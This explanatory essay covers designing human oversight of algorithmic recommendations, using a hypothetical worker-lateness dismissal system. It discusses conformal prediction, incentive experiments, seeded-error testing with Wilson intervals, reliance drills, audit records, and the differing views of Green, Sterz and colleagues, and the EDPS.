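Conformal prediction limits how often a list of options omits the right answer. The developer runs the software on past cases with known answers and sets the cut-off for including an answer so that the list contains the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. A person chooses when the list has several entries, but the software decides when there is only one. On certain tasks, people chose more accurately from such lists than from all the possible answers.

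The guarantee holds only on average, so up to about 100 lists in 2,000 could still lack the right answer, and a reviewer with no write-in box would get all of those wrong. The method also needs past cases with known answers, so it might work for deciding whether an absence was authorised, but not for deciding which sanction is fair.

How much choice the manager needs depends on the purpose of her oversight. Faas and colleagues, discussing their drone experiment, argue that someone who oversees a system to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes needs a meaningful choice and a good understanding of the situation. They think both matter less when the aim is only to improve performance.

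### During the review

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. The manager might have to open the site log before the "dismiss" button becomes active, or enter the strongest reason against dismissal. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes such steps as promising and cites experiments in which they improved joint decisions. But these steps slow down every file, including the easy ones, and people can learn to click through them.

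Explaining the recommendation better is a less reliable remedy. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. It reports an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. When the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple but limited explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. A fuller explanation would tell the manager more about how the software ranked the options, but it would not give her the evidence in the site log, which the software did not use.

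#### Paying people to think

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a reviewer who can accept the AI's answer or work out her own. A right answer earns her *γ*, a wrong one costs her *β*, and working it out takes effort worth *λ*. If she considers only her own interests, she accepts whenever

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

where *P*(AI) and *P*(H) are the chances that the AI and she would be right. Suppose she would be right 80% of the time, the effort costs her 2 minutes, and being right instead of wrong is worth 10 minutes to her. She will then accept the answers of an AI that is right only 60% of the time. A bonus of *λ*/*P*(H), here 2.5 minutes, for each right answer she works out herself would remove this distortion.

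Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted pictures. Participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, then accepted the label or chose one themselves. One group received no bonus, another received a flat bonus for every right answer they worked out themselves, and the rest received a larger bonus available only when the AI was less confident.

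| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer alone, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct on pictures where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but some of that reduction was fake. Participants admitted to choosing "solve" and entering a label they already agreed with just to collect the money. A firm that rewarded managers for recording their own analysis could expect some to copy the software's reasons instead.

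The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. Holstein and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but groups of 60 people are ordinarily far too small to detect such a difference. People with the targeted bonus also found the task more demanding and worked more slowly, so they got roughly 15 answers right each, compared with 16 for people without a bonus.

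A bonus for correct sanctions would be hard to run, because no later event shows which sanctions were correct. The firm can more easily stop penalising managers who disagree with the software. The EDPS cites Polish job centres, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

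#### Fewer files, or the right ones

Capping caseloads is the most direct remedy and probably the most expensive, because the personnel bureau would have to hire many more managers. The EDPS wants organisations to give reviewers enough time but does not say how many cases are too many.

Routing files by stakes takes less time, because only those such as proposed dismissals get a full review and managers sample the rest. Reviewers may also prefer it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops that gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, although the workshops were not designed to show which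 approach catches more errors.

The EDPS recommends sampling high-risk and low-confidence cases more heavily, while keeping the sample representative enough to reveal harm to particular groups. It also warns that sampling usually finds errors after the decision has taken effect, and doesn't help people whose files are not checked. Sampling therefore suits warnings that a worker can easily have removed. Under the British draft guidance, sampling would not count as human involvement in the unchecked decisions.

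### After the choice

Many organisations ask for written reasons only when a reviewer departs from the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues point out that this can deter people from overriding a result they doubt, if they think they could not justify doing so. The firm could ask for reasons for agreement as well, but agreeing would still be easier because the manager could paraphrase the card. To address this, the firm could require her to cite at least one fact from outside the card. If she lets a language model write the reasons, they provide almost no evidence of what she thought.

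A second reader can catch what the manager missed. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". In the sequential version, the second reader sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel version, both decide separately, so the first decision doesn't anchor the second reader.

Suppose two readers each catch 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would object to 84% of the wrong recommendations, but also to almost 10% of the sound ones. The firm should therefore review a recommendation more closely when a reader objects, rather than override it automatically. As with two people checking the same face match, the readers' mistakes will overlap, so the real gain is likely to be smaller, but the reading time still doubles. The EDPS gives no figures for how much a second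 reader helps.

### Testing a review with seeded cases

To test whether its reviews work, the firm can add errors to closed files and mix them with live ones. An error might be a clock that ran ten minutes fast or a site visit that the software ignored. The firm must make sure that no dismissal in a test file leads to a real letter. It should also include closed files with sound recommendations, because a manager who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

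Airports use Threat Image Projection software to insert pictures of fictional threats into X-ray scans of luggage at unpredictable moments. The software immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this method to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare.

Suppose a manager catches 12 of 20 seeded errors. Her estimated catch rate is 60%, but she might have been lucky or unlucky with those 20. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

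[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Seeded errors caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |

A test with only 20 errors hardly distinguishes a poor reviewer from a good one. A reviewer who catches only half of all errors would still catch 12 or more of the 20 about one time in four. The uncertainty also matters for judging whether the manager's review reduces errors overall. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, a manager with a 60% catch rate reduces errors only if she overrides fewer than 6.7% of sound recommendations. That limit would be 4.3% at the low end of the interval for her catch rate and 8.7% at the high end.

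Testing 20 managers with 20 errors each would give a much better estimate of their average, though still a poor estimate for any one manager. The firm could use the average to decide whether the review works, but it would be unfair to discipline a manager over one small test.

Reviewers also behave differently when they know they are being tested. A manager who hears that this week's files contain planted errors will open more logs, so the result shows her ability rather than her usual practice. If managers catch far more errors in announced tests than in unannounced ones, they probably have the skill but lack the time or motivation to use it. The firm can tell staff that tests take place without saying when, which is fairer than keeping the practice secret.

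Even unannounced tests can overstate how well reviewers catch errors. If 1,000 files contain 20 real errors and the firm adds 20 test errors, errors become about twice as common, and people tend to be more vigilant when they find errors more often. This bias matters less if the firm keeps adding test errors indefinitely, because the extra vigilance then helps reviewers catch real errors too.

### Reliance drills

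In a reliance drill, the firm rehearses for a failure of the software. It might switch off the recommendations for a morning to see whether managers can still decide. It might also reverse the ranking without warning in a training copy of the system and measure how long it takes anyone to report the problem. A drill also tests things that seeded files may miss, such as whether anything happens when a manager uses the send-back button and whether anyone answers when a manager asks for help.

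Some evidence supports using drills as training. Sterz and colleagues and the EDPS both cite research in which people who had seen the system fail during training became better at spotting its failures or less prone to automation bias. Green, reviewing similar research, concludes that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. Each drill takes working time, and the firm has to keep the false recommendations away from real workers.

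### What the record should hold

As the Uber judgment showed, a firm needs evidence of each review. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation and decision to the effect. For the late worker, a court or auditor would need:

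- the attendance data and other records as they stood at the time, including any the software did not read;
- the version of the software, with the weights, filters and instructions then in force;
- every option it generated, its score, and the reason for removing any of them;
- the screen as the manager saw it, including the wording, the order of the cards and anything hidden behind a link;
- her provisional decision, if she made one before seeing the cards;
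- which records she opened, what she asked, and what the software or the worker answered;
- her final choice and reasons, along with any second reader's view;
- what she had the power to do, her training, and how many files she had that day;
- the letter, any appeal and any later correction.

The firm should save the software's output instead of planning to regenerate it, since a language model may give a different answer next time. The records can also mislead, because they may show that the site log was open for four minutes but not that the manager read it. Detailed logs also put managers under surveillance, so the firm would need to limit who can use them and for what.

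### Two checklists

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The EDPS adopts these conditions with one change.

| Condition in Sterz and colleagues | In the lateness case | EDPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The manager can change what happens to the worker | The system lets her intervene and override |
| Epistemic access | She can find out about the site visits and knows what the software ignores | She has the information to understand and evaluate the output |
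| Self-control | She is alert enough to decide, and can follow through | She has "agency" and can override when appropriate |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent a wrongful dismissal, not just clear the file | Much the same, with more emphasis on the employer's influence |

Self-control concerns the manager's own state, so she lacks it if she is exhausted or the work is too dull for anyone to keep paying attention. Agency, as the EDPS uses it, is more about her position, and she lacks it if she fears the consequences of overriding, however alert she is. The EDPS discusses fatigue elsewhere in its report, but a firm that copied only its four conditions could overlook it.

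The two also differ in scope. Sterz and colleagues focus mainly on the individual. They show that their first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so the firm cannot fairly blame its manager for not knowing what was in the site log if it withheld the log from her. They also warn of role conflicts. A manager who has to keep every shift covered may not be the best person to protect a worker who is often late.

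The EDPS assigns most of this work to the organisation, supplemented by outside audits, feedback from the people affected and public information about whether oversight is genuine or symbolic. It also suggests that an organisation should presume the system is in effect deciding by itself where people rely heavily on its recommendations. The report gives this as design advice and expressly does not interpret the law.

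### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green sees a more basic problem than poor design. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require meaningful human input. He concludes that all 41 depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, which most research suggests they cannot do.

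Green argues that these policies fail to help and also do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed careless investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green also finds the *Loomis* ruling circular, because a risk score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless.

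Even perfect reviewers would not satisfy him. If a system is unjust when it works correctly, good reviewers only make it easier to defend.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm and its human oversight in writing before adopting them. He does not want the algorithm to decide alone. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and is trustworthy, and that the proposed oversight works. It would test the oversight in experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it once in use. The public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan before adoption. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

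The algorithm's proper role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, perhaps under supervision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

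### The case for keeping individual review

Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has settled what effective oversight means. They read the evidence as mixed and cite studies in which people caught a system's errors.

Prior approval is also limited because it assesses how a system performs in general, before individual cases arise, so it can't reveal that a particular worker's bus timetable has changed. An appeal can bring that to light, but only after she has lost her job.

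Green leaves room for individual review, so the dispute is largely about the burden of proof. He would presume that oversight is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise. That is reasonable when an agency justifies using a doubtful system by pointing to its human reviewer. But when the evidence is missing, he would usually have a person decide without the algorithm, and nobody may have measured that person's mistakes either. The EDPS wants individual oversight backed by institutional review before deployment.

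### Both approaches in the lateness case

Green writes about government but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. A private firm, which has no city council to consult, could put its written case to a union or works council.

His table would treat the lateness software's two tasks differently. Counting late arrivals needs little discretion, so the software can do it if the clocks are accurate. Choosing between dismissal and a later shift needs much more discretion, and the software is hard to call trustworthy there because it ranks the options by similarity to past decisions and does not read site logs. The firm should therefore remove the three cards and give the manager only the dates. To bring the cards back, it would have to show in trials that its own managers decide better with them than without them.

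Under individual review, a manager would still examine every proposed dismissal, with or without the cards, and the firm would use seeded files to check how well she did. Each approach would catch a different mistake. An institutional review should reveal that the software ignores site logs. This affects everyone who works at more than one site, and the firm could correct it once for all of them. The firm would learn about the bus timetable only if the manager had time to telephone the worker.
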